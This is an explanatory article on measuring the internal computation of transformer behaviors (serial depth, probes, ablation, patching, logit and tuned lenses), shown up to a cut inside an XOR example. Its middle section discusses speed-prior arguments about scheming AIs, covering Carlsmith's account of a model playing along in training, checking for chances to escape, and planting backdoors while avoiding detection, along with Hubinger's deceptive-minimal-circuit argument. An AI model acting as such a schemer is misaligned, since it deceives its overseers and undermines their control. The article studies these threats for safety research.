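# Measuring how much internal computation a behavior uses in a neural network with fixed compute

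## What a transformer computes, and why its cost does not vary with the task

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. One run of the network from input to prediction is called a forward pass. In a standard transformer, the forward pass uses the same fixed list of multiplications and additions for a nursery rhyme as for a problem in number theory.

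This makes it hard to say how much computation any one behavior of the network uses. Engineers care about this because idle layers waste money. Researchers who try to predict which goals training will produce care because their speed-prior arguments assume that some goals require more computation than others. If the network does the same amount of computation whatever the task, these arguments can't be right or wrong until someone defines what it means for one goal to require more computation than another.

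### Layers and the residual stream

The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each token position then has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and information passes between layers only through the stream.

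In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued it with "Austin". The model makes this prediction at the position of the last word, "is", but the word that settles the answer, "Dallas", comes one position earlier. The model therefore has to carry information from the position of "Dallas" to the position of "is".

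Attention does the carrying. At each position an attention head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. A layer has many heads, and they all work at the same time. The second part of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within a single position. It multiplies the vector up into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result back down. The whole update is

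h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

where h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l. The order matters a little. As Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write it out, attention works on a rescaled copy of h(l), and the MLP then works on a rescaled copy of h(l) + attention(l). The MLP can therefore build on what attention has just fetched. No layer overwrites the stream, and a layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

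The output head is a matrix applied after the last layer that turns the vector at a position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, in which the token lookup connects straight to the output head, can still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because that takes only the current token. It could not answer the Dallas question, because at the word "is" it has no access to "Dallas".

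Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. What layer 40 computes can affect layer 10 only through an emitted token, which enters the first layer as new input.

### Counting the operations

Multiplying a vector of P numbers by a matrix with N rows takes about 2NP operations, because each of the N results needs P multiplications and about as many additions. Nearly all the work in a transformer consists of these multiplications, and a forward pass uses each matrix entry once per token. A forward pass therefore takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a rule of thumb that also appears in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

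The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, works through a model with 64 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream. The model has about 16 billion parameters, so processing one token takes about 32 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Suppose it receives two ten-token prompts, one asking for 2+2 and the other for the last digit of 7 to the power 222 (9, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four steps). The matrix multiplications require about 320 billion operations for either prompt. The hardware performs the same operation whether it multiplies by zero or by 0.73, so a neuron that stays silent on an easy prompt saves no computation.

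Comparing positions with one another adds computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length. According to the textbook, the ratio of this computation to that of the matrix multiplications is T/8D, where T is the number of tokens and D is the size of the stream. The ratio is 0.03 percent for ten tokens, and the two amounts are equal at about 33,000 tokens. The added computation varies with the number of tokens in the prompt, but not with which tokens they are.

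*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same observation, that problems differ in difficulty while transformers use the same amount of compute on every token, and tries to eliminate the waste. Its design lets some tokens bypass a layer. It caps the number of tokens a layer may process, so the total compute is still known in advance, but the amount each token receives depends on the context. Mixture-of-experts models, which are more common, replace the single MLP with many and send each token through a few of them, typically two, so different tokens use different parameters but the same number of them.

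Looped transformers run the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes every token through its 22 layers twice, doing 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22. The amount of computation is still fixed unless the number of loops depends on the token, as it does in some designs.

At least one frontier model may be looped. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had used the method for part of GPT-6 Astra. Raschka thinks this highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Claims about "the standard transformer" may therefore need adjusting for some current systems.

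The total computation for an answer can vary with the task. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may produce fifty tokens for one problem and five thousand for another, and it runs a forward pass for each token. Each forward pass takes the same amount of computation, which makes it hard to see how much of that computation a behavior uses within a pass.

### What "less computation" can still mean

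Even at a constant total, one behavior might use less of the network than another in several senses, and they come apart.

One is **serial steps**. Some computations must wait for the result of others. To answer the Dallas question by reasoning, a network has to get from Dallas to Texas before it can get from Texas to Austin, so the second lookup has to happen later in the stack. Working out that the question asks for a capital, on the other hand, does not depend on Texas and can go on at the same time. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Width is the amount of computation done side by side at the same stage. (A network might also have memorized a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", which needs one step; Lindsey and colleagues found such a shortcut at work alongside the two-step route.)

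*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the distinction exact using circuit depth, an idea from complexity theory. A computation can be drawn as a circuit of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. It is also the time the computation takes if every operation has its own processor.

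Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer takes two serial steps, a multiplication and a nonlinearity. The second takes four, because each neuron multiplies its four inputs by their weights in parallel (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies the nonlinearity (one step). The output takes three, one for multiplication and two for addition. The total is 9 serial steps, though the network performs 47 operations. Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons raises the number of operations to 159 but the number of serial steps only to 11. Extra width adds few serial steps because summing n terms takes about log₂ n rounds of pairwise addition.

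The same gap is enormous in a real model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, stream size d and sequence length S:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. For the 64-layer model and a ten-token prompt this comes to about 4,400. So the 320 billion operations fit into some 4,400 rounds. Doubling the number of layers would double the rounds, while doubling the stream size would add about 6 percent. Across open models Sheffield and colleagues find that this depth correlates strongly with the plain layer count, which is a reason to accept layers as a rough unit of serial depth. There are exceptions. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro the depth per layer is much higher because of long serial computations that involve very few operations, and Sheffield and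 colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

These figures describe the architecture and are upper bounds on how much sequential computation one forward pass can do. They are the same for 2+2 and for the power of 7. Measuring how much of this maximum a behavior uses requires looking inside the trained network.

Width raises the same difficulty. Every neuron takes part in the arithmetic on every token, so the number of neurons that ran is the same for every task. A useful count includes only the neurons that affected the answer.

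A network can also spread work over **token positions**. A behavior may need only the last position, or it may depend on intermediate results that the network has stored at earlier ones. *Pause tokens* are filler tokens added to the input to give the network more positions to compute in. *Think before you speak* (2023) derives how many extra layers would use as much compute as a given number of pause tokens. Ignoring the comparisons between positions, adding ten pause tokens to a ten-token prompt doubles the compute, as would adding 64 layers to a 64-layer network. The extra layers also double the serial depth, whereas the extra positions leave it almost unchanged because the network processes them in parallel with the existing ones.

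A behavior may also **take capacity from other tasks** by occupying part of the stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream's dimensions as a kind of memory or bandwidth in high demand. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they must pass their results through it to equally many neurons in the later layers. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads clear old contents from the stream. If a behavior crowds out something else, training could press against it even though removing it would not reduce the number of operations.

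Finally, one could count the operations the behavior would take **if someone rewrote it as an ordinary program**. A calculator adds 2 and 2 in one operation. The Dallas question takes two table lookups, or one if the program stores a bigger table that lists a state capital for every city. The count therefore depends on which programs are allowed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a similar problem because they define a network's depth by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They have to limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant table of every input and its output would make any function shallow. Even with the limit, finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable. But the depth of any circuit within the limit that computes the function is an upper bound, and they report upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model they analyze and 11,662 for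 the largest.

The measures that interpretability researchers apply to trained networks cover serial steps, width and token positions. Some theoretical arguments are more about crowding in the residual stream and the length of an equivalent program, which these measures capture indirectly at best.

### Reading, intervening and features

To find out how much of the network a behavior uses, researchers either read the stream or change it.

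The usual tool for reading the stream is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the stream's contents at one layer. Suppose the stream held only two numbers per position, and after layer 20 "Dallas" and other Texan cities gave vectors near (3, 1) while Californian cities gave vectors near (1, 3). Then the rule "subtract the second number from the first and answer Texas if the result is positive" is a probe for the US state. A real probe has a weight for each of several thousand numbers and learns the weights from labeled examples. If it succeeds at layer 20 and fails at layer 10, the state became readable somewhere between those layers. This doesn't show that the network uses the state for anything, because the probe's success is partly a result of its own training.

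Interventions test whether the network uses a computation. Ablation is an intervention that removes part of the computation to see whether the output changes. Csordás and colleagues skip layer s by setting h(s+1) equal to h(s), so that the layer adds nothing, and then run the rest of the network. If one layer supplies "Texas" at the position of "Dallas", skipping it leaves the capital lookup without a state, and "Austin" should lose probability. If the probability doesn't fall, the layer was unnecessary for this prompt, though perhaps only because another route, like the memorized shortcut, was enough. A milder form of ablation replaces a vector with its average over many prompts, which erases the information specific to this prompt.

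Patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, we can save the stream from a run on the Dallas prompt, then run the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which should give "Sacramento", and replace the vector at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) do this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short family stories in which they change one relation. They measure how far the original answer comes back by comparing the gap between the two candidate answers' output scores across the runs. If "Austin" scores 4 points above "Sacramento" in the Dallas run, 4 below in the Oakland run and 2 above after the patch, the patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 0.75.

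Patching at different layers and positions shows when the network moves information. At the bottom of the network, patching the city's position fully restores the original prediction, because the city is the only difference between the prompts, while at the top, patching the final position does so, because the prediction comes from there. The network has moved the information by the layer in between at which the effect passes from the city's position to the final one.

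Layers and positions are coarse units. Lindsey and colleagues consider single neurons a poor finer unit because one neuron typically serves several unrelated functions. They instead use features, which are directions or units that each represent one interpretable property. For example, the activations of two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, as long as only one concept is active at a time. Each concept then has its own direction, though neither neuron corresponds to a single concept. In practice, researchers train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, to describe the first network's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

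Features also make interventions more precise. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "Texas" on the Dallas prompt and activated those for "California", without changing the prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

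## What speed-prior arguments predict, and what a measure must deliver

A model that does well on every training task may simply want to do the tasks well. Or it may want something else, such as power after its release, and do the tasks well because it expects its developers to retrain it otherwise. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model with this kind of ulterior motive a schemer. A schemer and a sincere model can behave identically in training, so developers cannot use training records to tell them apart. Speed-prior arguments are instead about the computation behind the behavior.

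A schemer has to reason from its real goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. This takes computation that a sincere model doesn't need. If training favors models that use less computation, it should tend to produce sincere models.

This argument rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The **computation premise** is that pursuing one kind of goal takes more computation than pursuing another that produces the same training behavior. The **selection premise** is that, among goals that fit the data equally well, training favors those that need less computation.

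Either premise can fail without the other. A schemer might use extra computation, but training might not be sensitive enough to respond to the difference. Or training might penalize computation heavily while the schemer uses almost no extra, because it reached its conclusion once and stored it. Researchers could test whether scheming takes extra computation by training two models to behave alike for different reasons and measuring how much computation each uses. To test whether training selects against that extra computation, they would also have to see which goals emerge from training when nobody has chosen the goal in advance.

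### Christiano's question and Hubinger's proof

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, meaning the one with the fewest logic gates, could contain an agent with its own agenda. He suspected that it could not. Suppose an agent inside the circuit uses 50 gates to work out whether to make good predictions, always concludes that it should, and then uses 1,000 gates to make them. Replacing the 50 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that has the same output and no step that could decide to predict badly.

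Christiano did not think the question mattered much in itself, because realistic learning procedures strongly favor simplicity as well as speed. He also saw an obstacle to proving the conjecture, which is that the agent's reasoning could be so entangled with the useful work that no efficient procedure would find the gates to cut. This obstacle is important for trained networks because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step during training, may never reach a smaller circuit even if one exists.

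In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. He agreed that a deceptive program wastes time checking whether it is still in training, but his counterexample uses tasks that require learning, such as classifying an image from a few labeled examples supplied with it. For a wide enough range of such tasks, the smallest circuit may search for a good model and then run whatever it finds.

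The proof has four steps.

1. Take a set of tasks, each with its own states, actions and rewards. Let the circuit L be the smallest one whose average return over the set reaches some threshold B.
2. Assume that L works by searching for a policy, and that on at least one of the tasks the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Merge the tasks into one large task. Each run starts in one of the original tasks, picked with equal probability, and never crosses into another. The return of any circuit on the merged task is then its average return on the originals. A circuit that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three tasks scores 0.7 on the merged one.
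4. Ask for the smallest circuit that reaches B on the merged task. The requirement is the same as in step 1, so the answer is L again. L is deceptive on part of the merged task, so there is a single task whose smallest solution is deceptive.

The pressure toward a small circuit applies to L as a whole, but not to the policies L finds, because the fastest search does not necessarily return the fastest policy. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

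Commenters pointed out that the formal steps contribute little. One noted that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other property, and that it never uses the assumption about search. It needs only a circuit that is smallest for the whole set and deceptive on one member. Hubinger agreed that the result generalizes and replied that the search assumption is meant to make the assumption in step 2 believable, so the dispute is about step 2.

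Another commenter objected to that step, arguing that if the pressure for speed removes deceptive reasoning, it should also remove search and leave only the search's result hard-coded in the circuit. In the extreme, the circuit would be a giant lookup table. Hubinger answered that a minimal circuit has to be small in both width and depth, which rules out a lookup table. The table grows with every problem it has to cover, whereas a learning algorithm does about the same amount of work per problem however many problems there are.

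Which program uses the least computation can depend on the measure. A giant lookup table is shallow, while a search can be compact but needs many rounds because each guess depends on the last. Lookup therefore tends to use less computation when we measure depth, and search tends to use less when we measure size.

Hubinger did not think his example carried over straightforwardly to real machine learning. It shows that penalizing computation is not guaranteed to prevent deception, but leaves open whether such a penalty would help in most cases. It also does not establish how much extra computation a schemer inside a trained transformer would use.

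### Average and maximum cost

"Speed prior" refers to a family of preferences. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) includes combinations of circuit size and depth, and of program length and running time. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* states the no-deception conjecture for a similar family. The conjecture is that, for tasks that do not require deception, a program is free of deception if it reaches a given level of performance with minimal running time, circuit size or circuit depth. Running time can mean the maximum or average number of steps over all inputs.

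The choice between maximum and average matters because a schemer can do its extra reasoning on easy tasks. Suppose a sincere program uses 20, 40, 60 and 100 steps on four tasks. A scheming program solves them the same way but adds ten steps of plotting on each of the first three, so it uses 30, 50, 70 and 100. Both have a maximum of 100, so a prior on the maximum penalizes them equally. Their averages are 55 and 62.5, so a prior on the average favors the sincere program.

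A standard transformer's layer count fixes the maximum, and developers can lower it by training a shallower network. The average is harder to control, because the network runs all its layers on the 20-step task as well. Developers could build networks that can stop early or run extra rounds, and penalize each round. They could also measure how much computation an ordinary network actually uses on each task and penalize that amount during training, but this would require interpretability tools that can measure it.

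### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divides the schemer's extra reasoning into three kinds. First, the model has to reason from a goal that lies beyond the current training episode to the conclusion that it should score well now. Second, it has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take over, and its developers may stage false chances to catch it. Third, it may undermine its developers while they still control it, for example by putting backdoors into the code it writes, in which case it also has to avoid detection and keep its cover stories consistent.

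He expects these to take different amounts of computation. Noticing that scheming would be advantageous may be quite easy. Checking could be hard for a model only somewhat more capable than people, and he compares it to deciding when to commit a crime in a surveillance state whose police keep setting traps. Undermining adds the most computation, but a schemer doesn't need to do it.

They would also appear at different times. A schemer might decide once to play along and store the conclusion, but it may have to repeat the check on many prompts. A researcher who measured only the initial decision could miss most of the extra computation, and one who used only arithmetic prompts would probably see no undermining.

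Carlsmith gives a number only for the decision. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. The decision takes at least ten steps, and the network starts working toward reward only after finishing them. Ten steps out of 10,000 is 0.1 percent of the computation that could have gone toward reward.

He compares this with the main advantage that people attribute to schemers, that their goals can be simpler. A sincere model has to represent what its developers want, perhaps including a concept such as honesty. Carlsmith supposes that this takes at most a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The schemer would then save at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters and lose 0.1 percent of the computation. He guesses that the loss matters more. The thousandfold ratio alone does not establish this, because nobody knows how many parameters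 a serial step is worth in training.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a step. At 10,000 steps for 1,000 layers, each layer performs ten steps, so the decision fits into one layer. But a step of reasoning, such as getting from Dallas to Texas, may well take a layer or more. At one layer per step, the decision would take 1 percent of the layers in Carlsmith's network and about 16 percent in a network with 64 layers. This range is large enough to change what a measure would have to detect.

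Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and names several ways it could fail. A network might do much of the scheming reasoning in parallel with its work on the task. If the decision used 1 percent of the width of one layer out of 1,000, it would take 0.001 percent of the total computation and might not delay the task at all. The figure may not apply to networks with more recurrent processing. A model with some form of memory would not have to repeat the decision on every forward pass.

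Caching the decision to "do well in training" takes up parameters, much as a goal does. Carlsmith adds that once the cached decision drives good behavior, training might fix it in place and remove the ulterior goal that produced it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

Even if the extra reasoning does require more computation, training may not respond to the difference. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how loosely training optimizes, and thinks a difference of 0.1 percent could easily be lost among larger influences, such as how much room the model gets for written reasoning or how early its developers stop training. Overall, he thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but that both effects could be too small to matter. His estimate still gives a rough size for the extra computation, which most versions of the argument leave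 out.

### The fixed-runtime objection

The most direct challenge to applying speed priors to neural networks came out of a dispute about the counting argument for scheming. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticized the argument that training will probably produce schemers because more goals are compatible with scheming than with sincerity. In the comments, Hubinger defended a version of the argument based on program length, and the discussion moved to whether theories about programs and circuits apply to neural networks.

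Belrose objected to applying conclusions about idealized learning procedures to gradient descent, which works very differently, and raised the same objection to priors over circuits. She also thought Hubinger was very likely wrong that minimal circuits can be deceptive. Her most relevant argument here is that speed priors and circuit priors do not apply to deep learning, because it adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit with fixed structure, size and running time rather than searching over programs or circuits of varying length.

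Hubinger replied that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size is trivially easy, and that he usually does so in this kind of analysis. Belrose asked for an example, such as a circuit prior whose circuits are all the same size. Hubinger had already said that he once hoped a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment but no longer thought so. He had also said that he now expected more from experiments than from theory.

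Belrose is right about the literal version of the argument. If every candidate network performs 32 billion operations per token, training cannot select for one that performs fewer. A speed prior can still apply to a fixed network if it penalizes using computation that could have improved performance. Carlsmith uses it this way when he speaks of compute that could be going toward reward. If scheming fully occupies one layer of a 64-layer network, the schemer has 63 layers left for the task, while a sincere model can use all 64. If the last layer reduces the error rate from 5.0 to 4.9 percent, the sincere model scores slightly better, which creates some selection pressure in its favor.

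Suppose that the task needs only 40 layers. The schemer uses 41 and the sincere model 40, so the premise that scheming takes more computation still holds. But both get the same score, so there is no longer a reason to favor the sincere model. The opportunity-cost version therefore predicts an effect only where the network is short of capacity. On a fixed set of tasks, the effect should weaken as the network grows.

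Training might also favor less computation for reasons unrelated to the score. Carlsmith distinguishes this possible bias toward speed in gradient descent from the possibility that extra reasoning lowers reward. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, might create such a bias because it tends to remove parts of the network that do not improve the score. But its penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so it penalizes a chain of ten small operations no more than a single operation that needs the same weights. It is also unlikely to remove a schemer's decision to play along if the model's good performance depends on that decision.

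Belrose and Pope make their own argument, which depends on serial steps. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, and suggest that scheming involves chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to implement in shallow networks. On this view, scheming needs a long chain of dependent steps, and networks may tend to learn short ones. This argument is compatible with a fixed running time, and a measure of serial depth could test both claims. Carlsmith, commenting on the essay, thought that direct evidence about what training favors would be more useful than further debate about counting arguments. He also repeated that the extra thinking scheming requires seems more important to him than the simpler goals it allows.

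### What a usable measure has to do

A usable measure must give a value for a particular behavior on a stated set of prompts. The number of operations and the architectural bound on serial depth don't do this, because they are the same for a schemer and a sincere model with the same architecture. The value must also be in a known unit. If a schemer uses no extra layers but 2 percent more of the network's width, that supports the premise that scheming uses more width and counts against the premise that it takes more serial steps. The prompts must resemble the model's training tasks, because the average-case argument concerns how much computation the model uses across all of them.

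The measure also has to track computation that the model uses, which requires interventions as well as probes. This is especially difficult for schemers, because on nearly every training prompt the check for a chance to escape returns "not now". If a researcher deletes the check, the model still behaves well on those prompts, so a measure based on the output would count the check as using no computation. The researcher therefore needs prompts on which the check would return "now", and must then show that the same mechanism also runs on ordinary prompts.

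Researchers can calibrate a measure on tasks whose number of steps they know. The measure should be higher when a model has to follow a chain of five links than when it has to follow two, unless the model has memorized a shortcut. If the measure stays flat as the chain grows, it evidently does not track serial steps, and finding no difference between a schemer and a sincere model with it would be little evidence about whether scheming takes more computation. The tasks also have to match in other respects, because a longer chain usually comes with a longer prompt and more opportunities for error.

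The result should not depend heavily on settings that researchers choose for convenience, such as the accuracy at which a probe counts as successful or the number of features in a dictionary. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a small example of how a reasonable definition can fail. Under a common test, a circuit is minimal if removing any single component can change the result substantially. The example circuit has a component A, which computes the whole output, and two constants, +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing either constant alone shifts the output, so all three components pass the test, even though A alone gives the same output. The circuit's measured size is three if the researcher removes components one at a time, and one if the researcher removes them in groups.

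The last requirement is resolution. By Carlsmith's figures, a measure would have to detect a difference of one layer in 1,000, or less if the reasoning runs in parallel with the task. Averaging over more prompts reduces the effect of random variation between prompts, but not of differences between models. If the number of layers a behavior uses has a standard deviation of three across prompts, a researcher needs about 72 prompts per model to put a one-layer difference two standard errors from zero. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights may also use different numbers of layers for the same task. If they typically differ by two layers, a one-layer gap between a single schemer and a single sincere model is no evidence that scheming uses more layers. The comparison therefore needs several models of each kind.

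## The layer at which an answer or concept can first be read off

Researchers can assign a depth to a behavior by finding the first layer at which its result is readable. If a probe first recovers "Texas" at layer 20, the measured depth is 20, though the network may not need 20 layers to work out the state. The method requires only ordinary forward passes and a way to read the residual stream, so researchers can apply it to almost any property for which they have labeled examples.

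To define the measure, choose a readout, which is any rule that turns the stream into a guess about the property. Let acc(l) be the readout's accuracy on held-out examples when its input is h(l), the stream as it enters layer l. The decodability layer for a threshold t is then

D(t) = the smallest l for which acc(l) ≥ t

The measured layer depends on the readout, the threshold, the examples and the token position. On the Dallas prompt, Texas might be readable at the position of "Dallas" from layer 10, but at the final word only from layer 25, after attention has carried it there. A researcher who probes only the final word would place the lookup 15 layers too late.

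### Probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a typical recipe for a linear probe. At each layer, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h(l) + b)

where w holds the probe's weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe learns from 70 percent of the labeled examples. Its score is the balanced accuracy on the rest, which is the average of its accuracies on the two classes.

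The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It applies the network's own output head to an intermediate layer:

logit lens(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Here W is the output head and norm is the rescaling that the network applies just before it. The network computes its final prediction in the same way, but from the sum of h(l) and everything the remaining layers add to it. The logit lens therefore gives the prediction the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

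nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, and it worked reasonably well on GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens fails on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. One reason is that the outputs of later layers do not average to zero, so the network may rely on a constant that the logit lens leaves out. The network may also represent the same feature in different directions at different layers.

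Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(l) = softmax(W · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

Training adjusts the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the network's final one. Because the target is the network's output and not the correct answer, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the network lacks.

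The readouts can give different layers for the same computation. Suppose the stream at the final word contains "Texas" by layer 20, but the network looks up the capital only at layer 30. At layer 20, the logit lens might show "Texas" or nothing sensible. The tuned lens might already show "Austin", because its matrix can do the lookup before the network does, by turning the direction for Texas into the output direction for Austin.

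A linear probe has even more freedom to do this. If every prompt asks for a capital, the answer is Austin exactly when the state is Texas, so a probe for the answer succeeds as soon as a probe for the state does. Adding prompts that ask for the largest city hardly helps, because a linear classifier can give "Austin" a high score when the stream contains both "Texas" and "capital". The probe can therefore do the whole second step of the Dallas question itself. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens over the tuned lens for a similar reason. They wanted to know how close the stream was to a state from which the answer could be read directly, not what it would become after further processing.

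The choice between the tuned lens and the logit lens matters more on some tasks than on others. Belrose and colleagues measured prediction depth, the number of layers after which a model's top prediction stops changing, and compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B had settled on each answer. On a set of science exam questions, the two lenses gave almost the same correlation, 0.53 and 0.51. On QQP, a task about pairs of questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so a researcher would have drawn opposite conclusions about whether examples learned later need more layers.

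The tuned lens does not always improve on the logit lens, though. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the two on tokens that represent parts of images. The tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of the tokens interpretable in one pair of models and did worse in the other three. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no significant difference between the lenses in an exploratory check with a single seed.

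According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the logit lens is highly informative in the final third of a network and often produces gibberish in the early layers. Curth and colleagues found that answers to their family-relation puzzles began to look like family relations about two-thirds of the way through every model they examined. Because these findings agree, the two-thirds point may be where the residual stream takes on the format of the output head, regardless of the question or how early the network worked out the relation.

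### A study of nine tasks

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained linear probes at every layer of nine open models on nine yes-or-no tasks. Their thesis was that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. The models are now old, but the study shows well how the measure behaves. These are the probe accuracies for five of the tasks at six depths of Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers:

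| Task | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement about a city's location true? | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Is this headline sarcastic? | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Is this claim common knowledge? | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Questions with implicit reasoning steps | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
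| Is the coin still heads up? | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

With the threshold of 0.7 that Jin and colleagues use, sarcasm is readable at the first layer, the city statements by a quarter of the depth, the coin by half and the reasoning questions by two-thirds. With a threshold of 0.9, the city statements become readable before sarcasm, and the last three tasks are never readable. The order of the first two tasks therefore depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

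On the common-knowledge task, the probe passes the lower threshold at the first layer apparently because it gives nearly every claim the same label, which is correct for about 74 percent of them. Its F1 score there is 0.05, on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1 and one that finds no positive examples scores 0. Balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem, because a probe that always gives the same answer gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong, and so scores 0.5.

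The study is weaker evidence for its thesis than the table suggests. Jin and colleagues sorted the tasks into easy and complex by how early the probes succeeded and how accurate they were, so the "complex" tasks should be expected to become readable later. They also found that putting a random string in front of the prompt made accuracy level off at a later layer in Gemma-2B, even though the question stayed the same.

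A further problem is that an answer can be harder to read off at the last layer than at an earlier one, as in the coin task. Each prompt describes a coin that starts heads up and several people who either flip it or don't. The answer can be read off with 88 percent accuracy at two-thirds of the depth but only 57 percent at the last layer. With about 100 prompts in the test set, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not a drop of 31.

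Accuracy also fell in later layers in other experiments. When Belrose and colleagues gave three small models prompts containing wrongly solved examples, accuracy peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance by the last. Curth and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on puzzles with ten links reached up to 50 percent at intermediate layers but ended at 10 percent. Its final top guess was often a blank line to fill in, perhaps because the prompts did not follow the chat format it was trained on. D(t) is the first layer above the threshold, so later losses don't affect it. Prediction depth is the layer at which the guess stops changing. If a model reaches the right answer at layer 25 of 40 but switches to another for good at layer 38, the two measures differ by 13 layers and describe different answers.

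### Reading the XOR of two properties

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no properties is true when exactly one of them holds. A linear readout cannot compute it from the two properties, although it can compute "Texas and capital". If the properties are a and b, each 0 or 1, the readout's score is ua + vb + c, where u, v and c are constants. To match XOR, the score would have to be positive for (1,0) and (0,1) and negative for (0,0) and (1,1). But the first two scores add up to u + v + 2c, and so do the last two, so the same sum would have to be both positive and negative. A linear readout can get at most three of the four cases right, which is 75 percent accuracy if all four are equally common.

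It would seem, then, that a successful XOR probe shows a step that the network took. Yet a single neuron with arbitrary weights can be enough to make the probe succeed. Take

r = max(0, 0.7a − 0.4b − 0.1)

| a | b | r | −2a + b + 5r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

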